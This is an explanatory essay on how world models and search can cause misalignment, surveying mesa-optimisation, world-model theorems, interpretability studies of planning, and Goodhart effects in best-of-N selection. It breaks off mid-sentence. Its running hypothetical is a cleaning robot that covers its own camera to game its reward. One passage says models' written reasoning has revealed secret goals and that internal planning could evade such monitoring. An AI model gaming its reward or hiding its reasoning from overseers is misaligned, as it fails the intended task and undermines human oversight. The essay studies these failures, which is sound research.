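# Representation and optimisation as sources of misalignment: how explicit world models and search can undercut the goals they are meant to serve

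## What it means for a system to represent the world and to optimise

In AI safety research, misalignment means a system's pursuit of something other than what its designers want. It differs from incompetence because a misaligned system may succeed completely at the wrong thing. According to one long-standing argument, misalignment can come from two abilities that engineers deliberately build into systems: predicting what actions will lead to, and searching among possible plans for the best one. These abilities let a system reach results that a simpler system cannot, but they can also lead it to plans that score well on the goal its designers gave it and fail to achieve the goal they had in mind.

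The designers of a robot that cleans an office at night want clean floors, which is the intended goal. They have no simple way to write "clean floors" into software, so they give the robot one point for every minute in which its camera detects no dirt. This reward is the specified objective. Researchers also call it a proxy because it stands in for the intended goal.

The reflex version of the robot follows a fixed rule: if the camera shows dirt, drive there and sweep; otherwise, keep roaming. A rule that turns a system's observations into actions is a policy, and the reflex robot has only a policy. The planning version has three more parts. A world model predicts what each action would lead to. An evaluator scores each predicted result, here by the number of minutes without visible dirt. Search generates candidate plans, runs them through the model and the evaluator, and keeps the one with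 the highest score. A system that chooses its actions this way is a planner.

Suppose the planner looks one hour ahead, and the office takes twenty minutes to sweep. Sweeping first and resting afterwards earns 40 points. But if the world model also includes the effect of hanging a dust cloth over the lens, the planner can find a higher-scoring plan. Spending one minute draping the cloth and then standing still for 59 earns 59 points and leaves the floor dirty. The prediction is accurate, the sum is right, and the search has returned the highest-scoring plan, so no part of the system has malfunctioned.

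The reflex robot will not work this out, because it does not compare plans. Its lens could still end up covered if its designers tune the rule by trial and error, keeping the variants that earn the most points. If one variant happens to snag a cloth on the camera, the tuning will favour that variant. The search then happens during training, over possible rules, and the robot in the office only follows the rule that was selected.

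### What counts as a world model

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the idea of a world model to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of their surroundings and try out actions in them before acting. It also reports that AI researchers have no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. The survey *World Models* (2026) finds the same disagreement and identifies where it arises. In model-based reinforcement learning, where a system learns from reward with the help of a predictive model, the term refers fairly exactly to a learned model of how one state follows another, together with a predictor of reward. Elsewhere, engineers apply it to video generators that do not represent actions at all.

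The definition matters for the cleaning robot because lifelike footage of offices does not help it choose between sweeping and covering the lens. It needs predictions that depend on what it does. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026) uses "world model" in this sense, for a model that takes in a state *s* and an action *a* and produces a next state *s′* drawn from a distribution *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*). Applying the model repeatedly predicts a sequence of events for each plan.

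*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a weaker standard that is easier to test. It leaves out actions, so a network can have a world model just by representing the current state of the world. In its example, a robot vacuum cleaner's network reduces a camera image of a living room to the robot's state on a floor plan. Formally, some simple function, such as a linear one, must be able to read this reduced state from the network's internal activity, and the result must match what one would get by simplifying the room itself.

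That requirement alone is too easy to meet, so Li and his co-authors add three conditions. An equally simple function must not be able to read the same state directly from the input, or the network has learned nothing. The state should not be readable from the output either, since the task would then have forced the network to represent it. The state should also have a causal effect on the network's output. Their best example is a network that earlier researchers trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the reviewer's sentiment, and when the researchers fixed that neuron at zero or one, the network wrote negative or positive text accordingly.

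On this account, a system can predict accurately without having a world model. A program could predict every board in noughts and crosses from a table of move sequences, and Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. A world model in their sense may also be insufficient for planning, because a network might pass all their tests for a floor plan and still be unable to predict what putting a cloth over the lens would do. The argument about misalignment depends on a stronger sense of "world model", in which the system can predict the effects of actions.

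### Optimised systems and optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" of outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The paper uses a bottle cap to show that something can be optimised without being an optimiser. Engineers go through many shapes and keep one that holds the water in, but the cap itself does no searching. Whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs now, not on how it was produced. The planning robot is therefore an optimiser from its first night, while the reflex robot does not become one through months of tuning.

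The other example is evolution, which selects organisms, roughly, for the spread of their genes. Plants carry out routines that evolution selected. Humans also plan for things they care about, so a person can decide not to have children. A trained network that runs its own search would relate to its training somewhat as humans relate to evolution.

Under this definition, a thermostat is not an optimiser. It has an explicit objective, the stored target temperature, but it does not search. It only compares a reading with the target and switches the heating on or off. A guided missile may come closer to being an optimiser. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) describes how a missile can track its target with a simple world model and have an explicit objective, yet probably steers by formula rather than by search. A lookup table neither searches nor has an objective, even if whoever filled it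 in searched for the best possible move for every entry.

Gradient descent, the procedure that trains most neural networks, easily meets the definition of an optimiser. It repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce an error score, so the candidates are settings of the parameters, and the score is there in the code. Hubinger and his co-authors treat humans as the model example of an optimiser produced by another optimiser, and this example motivated their definition. But Barnett, in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, argues that humans plainly fail the definition, since most of the optimising they do is implicit.

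Demski objects that the definition covers only what he calls selection. A selection process can try out any candidate, see how good it is and throw it away. A control process, such as the missile in flight, gets only one path and has to make it a good one. Plants are controllers that achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings, with no visible target written down anywhere. A chess program does both, because it uses an internal search to control the course of a real game. Demski infers that a planner's search picks what is best *according to the world model*, which may not be what gets the best results in the world.

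*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system without reference to its internal workings, as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of end states, and keeps doing so when disturbed. For example, a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent will still get there if a programmer overwrites its estimate halfway through. A tree fits this definition well, a ball in a valley fits it weakly, and a network that labels faces in photographs does not fit it. Researchers have not agreed on how to define optimisation, and the research page *Defining optimization* lists an exact definition among its core open problems.

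In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger said he looks inside a system because two networks can behave identically throughout training and then differ in a new situation, when one searches for whatever meets an objective and the other runs a bundle of heuristics. The reflex robot and the planning robot, for example, may sweep the same floor in the same way for months and behave differently only when somebody leaves a cloth within reach. That seems a good reason to keep the internal definition here. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, however, that they assume search brings coherent objectives with it, and that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the behaviour that worries them.

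### Whether the goal is a separate part

The phrase "explicitly represented" is the weakest point in the definition. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Ngo calls the concept tricky and asks what, if anything, a human brain explicitly represents. Ngo also complains that the definition groups gradient descent, which only takes small local steps, with humans who plan. He instead proposes six traits that come in degrees: awareness of being part of the world, planning, choosing by outcomes, concern for large scales, coherence and flexibility. In *On Goal-Models* (2026), Ngo doubts that goals are scores at all. An architect with a cathedral in mind has something more like a picture of how the world should be, and might find it hard to score a cathedral that falls short of it. Ngo adds that the idea is unfinished because he does not know what a world model is.

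The tests for world models devised by Li and his co-authors suggest a more precise definition of an explicit objective. An objective could count as explicit when a simple function can recover it from the system's internal state, and when changing that state redirects the system in a predictable way. The planning robot's objective meets both conditions. If its designers replace the scoring rule with one that counts coffee cups returned to the kitchen, the robot will start collecting cups, using the same world model and search. Flint calls this property retargetability.

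Trained networks may not have such clearly separate parts. Carlsmith (2023), in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, contrasts a mind that has a "goal slot" and a separate engine for pursuing whatever goal fills it with a mind whose apparent goals emerge from a messy mix of local habits, impulses and rules of thumb. Carlsmith puts humans somewhere in the middle, since they can reason through an unfamiliar task but also act out of habit, such as when they reach for the biscuit jar without having decided to. He expects pressure towards both kinds of mind, because explicit reasoning helps with varied tasks and good habits help with speed in a narrow setting. A bond trader with the right instincts will often beat one who reasons out every trade, but the same instincts would work badly in another market.

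In a messy system, nobody can correct a misaligned goal by editing one part, because the system's goals and abilities are mixed together. Messy systems can also still seek power, as humans do. Carlsmith nonetheless counts confusion about goal-directedness, especially the habit of picturing AI systems as tidy maximisers, among the most likely ways that thinking about alignment has gone wrong.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One existing measure scores how well a system's behaviour fits the hypothesis that it is optimising for a given goal. They apply this measure to a mouse in a maze. If the maze contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other, so the measure cannot distinguish a mouse that is after cheese from one that is not. Even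 with cheese in the maze, an observer has to decide whether the goal is this piece, any piece, or relief from hunger. The problem is more acute for the cleaning robot, because an ordinary night's sweeping fits equally well with the goals of clean floors, floors that look clean to the camera, and points.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that examining a network's internals helps, because different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. It did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against the method they were criticising, which uses a network's activations (the values it computes while running) rather than its weights. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) instead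 combines tests of behaviour with tests of internals, on the grounds that behaviour alone can mislead: a system may pursue the goal but fail for lack of skill, or behave well only because good behaviour serves some other goal.

The case for observer-dependence is strongest for opaque networks and weak for a planner whose code contains a scoring rule. The argument about misalignment also does not require a deep sense of the word "goal". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts it in terms of how a system's behaviour is selected, which actions are open to it and what those actions lead to. For the robot, these are the rule that ranks its plans, the cloth within its reach and a dirty floor in the morning.

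### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. The objective, or the system's representation of it or of the world, is wrong somewhere.
2. Some of the places where it is wrong score high.
3. The world model brings some of those places within reach.
4. Search finds them.

If all four hold, the system settles on a plan that scores well and fails the intended goal.

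Turning a rich goal into a score loses something, but the resulting errors don't necessarily raise the score. If the camera mistakes a coffee-coloured tile for dirt, the robot loses points and wastes an hour scrubbing the tile, and no plan can use the mistake to score higher. Covering the lens is different because the resulting error *adds* points. Objectives differ in how many errors of that kind they contain, so an argument for misalignment has to establish the number case by case or show why such errors should be common.

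Which strategies a system can use depends partly on what its world model covers. To discover that draping a cloth over its camera lens changes its score, a robot must model the cloth, the lens and the link between the lens and the score, so its model must include part of the robot itself. Ngo notes that a system could have a highly sophisticated world model that leaves out the system and its outputs. A cleaning robot that modelled floors very well but not its own camera would keep sweeping. The robot would also need an arm to drape the cloth.

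Finally, the search may be too weak to find a plan that exploits the reward. Suppose one candidate plan in 10,000 covers the lens, and the robot draws its candidates at random. If it compares ten plans, the chance that at least one of them covers the lens is about 0.1 per cent. If it compares 100,000, the chance is above 99.99 per cent. The reward, the camera and the world model are the same in both cases, and only the optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly the process favours high scores, has changed. The larger search also finds better sweeping routes, which is the reason to use it.

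The first premise covers errors from three sources, which the following notation distinguishes. Let *U* be the value the designers would put on an outcome, *R* the reward they specify, and *p* the way the world actually responds to actions. The planner has its own versions of *R* and *p*, a scoring rule *R̂* and a world model *p̂*. The designers want the action that maximises the expected value of *U* under *p*, but the planner takes the one that maximises the expected value of *R̂* under *p̂*.

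The gap between what designers want and what they specify is the gap between *U* and *R*. The covered lens falls into it.

The difference between *p* and *p̂* is the gap between the world and the system's model of it. If the robot learned its model on hard floors, for example, the model might wrongly predict that one fast pass of the brush will lift all the dust from a thick carpet. The plan then scores highly but leaves the carpet dirty. A single bad forecast would be incompetence, but this failure is relevant here because the error makes the plan look better than it is, and the search selects the plan for that reason.

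The specified objective, *R*, can differ from the one that the system acquires in training, *R̂*, when the scoring rule is itself a product of training, but not when engineers copy the reward straight into the planner. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, training with a reward does not show that the system maximises that reward in use. For example, if all the dirt in the training offices was small and dark, the robot might learn to clear small dark things off the floor. In a new office it would then efficiently dispose of somebody's memory stick, although the reward function never rewarded this.

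Hubinger and his co-authors call the problem of closing the gap between *U* and *R* outer alignment, and the corresponding problem for *R* and *R̂* inner alignment. This distinction does not treat errors in the world model separately. A planner with the right objective can still choose badly because of such errors, and a longer search through the same faulty model gives it more chances to do so.

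## Whether trained networks contain world models and search

The argument applies only to systems that predict the results of their actions and search among plans. Engineers who write a planner know it does both because they programmed it to. Nobody designs the inner workings of a trained network, so researchers have had to use proofs and experiments to find out whether networks contain similar mechanisms.

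Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, argued that an intelligent machine can do without a central model. He built mobile robots from simple units that ran in parallel, each connecting perception directly to action, and the robots moved around ordinary offices without supervision. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, sum up this position as the claim that the world is its own best model. The reflex cleaning robot works on that principle, since it can look at the floor at any moment and has little need to predict it. Richens and his co-authors grant that networks trained without a built-in model have since done well on a wide range of tasks, but they prove that an agent able to pursue enough different goals must have learned a model anyway.

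### The world-model theorem

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the whole state, the probability of each transition stays fixed over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The theorem therefore doesn't cover environments where the agent can make irreversible mistakes, such as breaking a vase.

A goal is either a series of steps to complete in order, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such series. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest series. The agent receives a goal as an instruction. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times the best chance any policy could have. This requirement is called a regret bound, and *δ* is the failure rate.

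Richens and colleagues show how to extract a world model from such an agent by giving it goals and watching what it does. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often one pass of a robot's brush lifts the dust from a carpet. The researcher gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press a left-hand button and then get *at most r* clean results in ten passes, or press a right-hand button and then get *more than r*. If a pass works 70 per cent of the time, more than six successes in ten is more likely than not, but more than seven is not. A competent robot therefore presses the right-hand button when *r* is six and the left-hand one when *r* is seven. The researcher sees the switch at seven and infers a probability of about 0.7. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome, the researcher can build a complete table of transition probabilities without looking inside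 the robot.

An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late. The theorem limits the resulting error in each estimate to

√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ),

where *p* is the true probability of the transition. With *p* = 0.7 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for an agent that handles goals of depth 101, and about 0.007 at depth 10,001. Even at a failure rate of 0.9, the limit at the greater depth is about 0.02. An agent can therefore be quite unreliable and still have to contain an accurate model, provided that its goals are long enough.

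The guarantee is weak for rare events. If *p* is 0.001, the limit on the error at depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 is nearly 0.005, almost five times the probability. The guarantee also covers only the parts of the world that the agent's goals involve. The cleaning robot's competence at sweeping does not show that its model includes what happens when it drapes a cloth over its lens. To learn that from the robot, a researcher would have to give it goals about cloths and lenses, and the robot would have to be good at achieving them.

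The theorem does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. To achieve a goal in the next state, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover even rough transition probabilities from the behaviour of an agent that is optimal only for such goals. The reflex robot, which drives towards whatever dirt it sees, is much like such an agent.

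They also tried the procedure on agents that break the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank with depth at about the rate in the formula.

The original proof requires an agent that sees everything and never acts at random, and few real systems meet either condition. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements. For agents that randomise, the failure rate must be below one half and the estimates are less precise, but the error still falls towards zero as goals get deeper. Cifuentes also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough for the proof.

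### Why a recoverable model may not be in use

Suppose a robot looks up its actions in a table that a planner filled in for every goal and situation. Testing this robot with the either-or goals would recover the same transition probabilities as testing the planner, yet the robot predicts nothing and compares no plans. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent plans with it.

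The robot would still use any trick the planner had found, such as covering the lens, but it could not discover a new one.

The theorem also conflicts with Brooks less than its title suggests. Brooks objected to a central representation as a component of the machine. The theorem requires a sufficiently general policy to contain information about how the world responds, but that information could be spread across many units that each link perception to action.

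The procedure recovers how the real world behaves, which may differ from what the agent expects. Richens and colleagues note that if we instead assume the agent acts nearly optimally *by its own model*, the same questions recover that model, including its mistakes.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

To find out whether a network uses a model to plan, researchers have to examine its internal activity and change it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, using a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the level unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error over 250 million moves, and its designers gave it no model of the game. It runs its three layers three times before every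 move.

Bush and his co-authors guessed that if the network had a plan, it might record for each square the direction in which a box will next leave, or the direction from which the player will next arrive, or that neither will ever happen. They trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to predict these facts from the network's 32 activations at that square. The probes did far better than similar ones that read the board directly. Drawn on the board, the predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and a longer route that worked sometimes replaced a blocked one. The paths became more accurate when the researchers held the player still for five steps, which gave the network more time to compute.

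The researchers then altered the plans in 200 levels they had built so that the player could take a short or a long route. They wrote "never" into the network's activity along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one. The player solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer altered. With random changes of similar size, it did so in 28 to 34 per cent. In another 200 levels, they tried to reroute a box in the same way and succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, against 4 to 32 per cent for random changes. This is good evidence that the network acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples in which a bad path turned into a better one.

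Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Its memory consists of 96 channels, each covering the whole board. In many of them, a high value on a square means that a box there will move in the direction assigned to that channel. Taufeeque and colleagues classed 59 channels as carrying paths. When they erased what these channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5 per cent, while doing it to 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

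The weights between these channels extend a path by one square in the right direction, so they encode how a push changes a box's position. This is part of a transition model, which the network learned without being given one. When a path runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so a different path can grow. Where two paths conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The researchers understood the mechanism well enough to improve it. The network had trained on boards ten squares wide, and they got it to solve a level forty squares wide by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4. They found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other networks they had trained separately.

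The network generates candidate paths and discards those that fail, which comes close to the search in Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser. It is less clear whether its objective is explicit. The aim of getting boxes onto targets seems to be encoded partly in the weights that start paths at the targets, so replacing one part may not be enough to give the network a different aim.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

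Leela Chess Zero is a chess program in which a network suggests moves and separate software searches through them. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the search software. The network picks a move in a single pass through 15 layers and still plays very strongly. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that it solves but a weaker network does not. For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly, copied the network's activity at one square from the altered position into the original, and measured how far the odds of the correct move fell.

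The square where the player's following move would land, after the opponent's reply, mattered unusually much. Replacing its activity in layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13. Apart from the altered square and the landing square of the first move, the most influential other square lowered the log-odds by only 0.55. A probe could also read the following move from the network's activity with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent in an untrained copy. Jenner and his co-authors stressed that they had followed only one line of play in each puzzle and had not tested whether the network compares several, which search would require.

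Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined that question using 609 positions with two about equally good first moves. Interfering with a later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as one would expect if the network weighs the consequences of both. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, though the signal for the seventh was faint. The mechanisms varied greatly with the type of position, and Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

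Even where look-ahead finds the best move, the network may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would play if it stopped at each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the solution and the final output did not. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had described was still working in these positions, but the later layers favoured safer moves, and 87 per cent of the lost solutions involved sacrificing a piece. In 97 per cent of cases, the part of the network that predicts who will win rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network played. When Sandmann and colleagues weakened the tendency towards safer moves, the network recovered 71.7 per cent of the solutions.

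This complicates the fourth premise, that search finds the harmful plan. A learned habit can stop a system from acting on a plan that its search has found. In chess, this makes the network lose games, but a habit of caution could also keep a system from using a harmful trick. Such a habit would be an unreliable safeguard, though, because Sandmann and colleagues removed much of the chess habit's effect with a modest change to the network's activity.

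### World models and planning in language models

Language models are harder to study than game-playing networks because their tasks are more varied. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* simplifies the problem by having GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, walk to a goal square in a grid written out as text. A small neural network, trained as a probe on the model's activity, identified the contents of about 70 per cent of the squares. It located the model and the goal to within two squares on average, but it was poor at locating walls. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58 per cent would have been right on the map decoded by the probe. Some of that agreement must be chance, since there are only four possible moves, but the result suggests that many of the errors came from the model's imprecise representation of the grid.

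This is weak evidence of a world model by the tests of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. A linear probe scored only 39 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for the small network, and the model's input already contained the whole grid. Changing the activity in a single layer did not change the model's moves. The decoded map covers only where things are, so a separate probe tested for plans. Before the model had written any reasoning, this probe correctly predicted the model's first five moves in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing.

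The first evidence that a language model acts on a plan came from poetry. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. In one example, the first line of a couplet ends with "grab it" and the model finishes the second with "starving rabbit". According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the researchers found the model preparing words that rhyme with "grab it" as early as the break between the lines. When they altered its representation of the planned word, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed. Anthropic reports that the researchers had guessed the model wrote word by word without much forethought.

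Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turn this result into a definition of latent planning with two conditions. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word, and also to write a context that suits it. Reading a future word from the model's activity is not enough, because a probe could also predict the future output of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, and such a model does not need to plan.

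Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", the model must already represent the next word, "accountant". Only the largest model reliably wrote "an" when it was correct. Switching off its internal features for the coming word made it perform worse. When models chose the wrong article, strengthening these features often corrected it, including in some of the smaller models.

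The same models showed little planning in couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen changed features at the end of the first line, the 14-billion-parameter model switched to a new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. The model selected a rhyme early but mostly did not build the line towards it, since the words it wrote before the new rhyme made that rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did.

*What's the plan?* (2026) also requires evidence of both kinds of planning, but reaches a more positive conclusion, reporting such evidence in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The disagreement may come partly from how each study measures whether a line prepares for its rhyme, which is much harder to judge than whether the line rhymes. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between places in a network where a probe can read the coming rhyme and places where replacing the activity changes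 the rhyme, and counts only the second kind as causally active.

All these models are far weaker than the best systems of 2026, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increases with model size, so the results are a poor guide to how much planning the strongest models do internally. The results also concern plans for text a few words ahead, such as choosing "rabbit" early, which does not require a model of how the poem will affect its reader.

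### Where the search takes place

The experiments on verse and chess test for search within a single forward pass, one run of the network from input to output. A pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can depend on one another. The Sokoban network partly avoids this limit by carrying its plan over from one move to the next.

A language model can also search in writing. If it writes down a plan, finds a fault and tries another, each attempt becomes input for later passes, so the search can continue for much longer than the layers alone would allow. Bush and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained largely by reinforcement learning, which corrects itself in its written reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B seems to make part of its choice while writing, since a probe could predict its first move in 41.5 per cent of cases before it reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards.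 Written search also leaves a record that people can check. Hanna and Ameisen note that researchers have read models' reasoning and caught them pursuing secret goals, and worry that a model which planned internally could escape this check.

In other systems, ordinary software does the searching. The full Leela program uses Monte Carlo tree search. The network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win from each position, the software spends more time on moves that look good by either measure, and the program plays the move it has examined most often. This search is written in the code, so no probe is needed to detect it. The network also trains on the results of such searches, which may help to explain why it learned to look ahead by itself. It still influences the full program's search, because the software spends less time on moves that the network rates as unlikely.

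Software can add search to a language model by generating many answers with it, scoring them and keeping the best. The combined system searches even if the model itself never compares answers.

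## Choosing the best-scoring option on an imperfect measure

Engineers call this method best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of answers to choose from. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats it as a random search for a high-scoring output. Best-of-N sampling needs no world model or planning, so it is the easiest place to study the effects of searching harder for high scores on a partly wrong measure.

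The general worry is known as Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is not always true. Choosing by an imperfect measure can keep improving the result as the number of candidates grows, but it can also achieve nothing or do harm. The outcome depends mostly on the kind of errors the measure makes.

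### Why the winner disappoints

Each candidate's score is *S* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is its true value to the designers and *X* is the error. Suppose *V* and *X* are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A candidate picked at random is then worth 0 on average.

The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score among 100 candidates is about 3.5. Value and error have equal variance, so on average half of a high score is value, and the top-scoring candidate has a value of about 1.8. With 10,000 candidates, the highest score is about 5.4 and that candidate's value is about 2.7.

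The larger search found a better candidate, but the gap between score and value also grew, from 1.8 to 2.7. Decision theorists call this shortfall the optimiser's curse. It occurs even when the measure is unbiased. The errors here average zero across all candidates, but picking the top score favours candidates with positive errors.

A designer who knows how much the values and errors vary can correct for the curse by multiplying each score by

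Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*X*)),

which is one half in this example. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act in, considers this the easiest version of Goodhart's law to beat, since Bayesian statistics supplies the correction. If every score is equally reliable, the correction lowers expectations without changing the winner. It matters more when reliability varies. Suppose one candidate scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25, and another scores 4 with an error variance of 3. The corrected scores are 2.4 and 1, so the first candidate is the better choice.

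Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests choosing with one measure and using a second, with independent errors, to estimate the winner's true value. In the example with 100 candidates, the winner would average 1.8 on the second measure. This stops working if designers start choosing by the second measure too.

### Errors with heavy tails

These results depend on how rare very large errors are. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. One example is Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, in which about one error in 7,000 is above 20, something that would essentially never happen with normal errors. The table shows approximate averages for both kinds of error, with true values still following the standard normal distribution.

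| Candidates | Winner's score (normal errors) | Winner's value (normal errors) | Winner's score (heavy-tailed errors) | Winner's value (heavy-tailed errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 14 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 30 | 0.2 |

When a measure's errors are heavy-tailed, picking the best-scoring of ten candidates works fairly well, but picking the best-scoring of 10,000 is hardly better than picking at random, even though the top score is higher.

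If value and error are both normally distributed, a candidate that scores 10 most likely has a value of about 5 and an error of about 5, because a single draw of 10 is far rarer than two draws of 5. If the errors have a heavy tail, the candidate is much more likely to have an ordinary value and a very large error, so its score carries almost no information about its value.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. If errors are independent of value and heavy-tailed, and values have a sufficiently lighter tail, the average value of the accepted candidates falls back to the average for all candidates as the acceptance threshold rises. If the errors instead have light enough tails and value has no upper limit, the average value rises without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that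 heavy-tailed values can also make the measure reliable. If superb candidates are more common than huge errors, the score becomes an excellent guide to value among the highest-scoring candidates.

Many real tasks put a ceiling on value, since an answer cannot be better than correct. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show how the value of the top-scoring candidate then changes as more candidates are added, assuming independent errors. With normal errors, it approaches the ceiling. With errors whose tails fall off exponentially, it levels off somewhere below the ceiling, and with heavy-tailed errors it returns to the average. That return can require a very large number of candidates. In their simulations of up to 512 candidates, Student's *t* errors with six or fewer degrees of freedom always produced a decline, but with 30 degrees of freedom the value was still improving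 at 512, so a test of that size would miss the eventual decline.

### When selection does harm

In the table, more search eventually does worse than less search, but the winner is never worse on average than a random candidate. The search can do worse than random choice only if the errors depend on the candidates' true value, because with independent errors a better candidate is always at least as likely to win as a worse one.

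Gui and colleagues give a simple case in which the errors are normally distributed, and so have light tails, but their spread varies with the candidate's value. As the number of candidates grows, the top-scoring candidate's value approaches whichever level has the most variable errors. If the worst candidates have the most variable errors, the search ends up choosing one of them.

The office-cleaning robot could easily be in this position. Plans for sweeping have predictable scores, while plans for interfering with the camera mostly score badly, perhaps because the robot jams its arm and wastes the hour. But a few of the camera plans score close to the maximum. In a small sample of plans, interfering with the camera would look like a poor idea by the robot's own score, but a large enough sample would include the high-scoring plan of putting a cloth over the lens.

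Selection can also be useless without heavy-tailed errors if the errors depend on the true value. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, the measure is exact for very good and very bad candidates but noisy for those in the middle. The errors are normally distributed and average zero at every level of value. The highest scores still go to middling candidates with large positive errors, so strict selection achieves nothing. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) construct a case with heavy-tailed errors in which large errors accompany low values, and selection drives the value to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if value has no minimum, the loss can grow without limit.

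For tasks with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe the search as a contest between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores. Right answers have the higher average, *μ*<sub>c</sub> against *μ*<sub>w</sub>, but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, *σ*<sub>w</sub> against *σ*<sub>c</sub>. The difference in averages matters most in a small sample and the difference in spread matters most in a large one. The best wrong answer catches up at roughly

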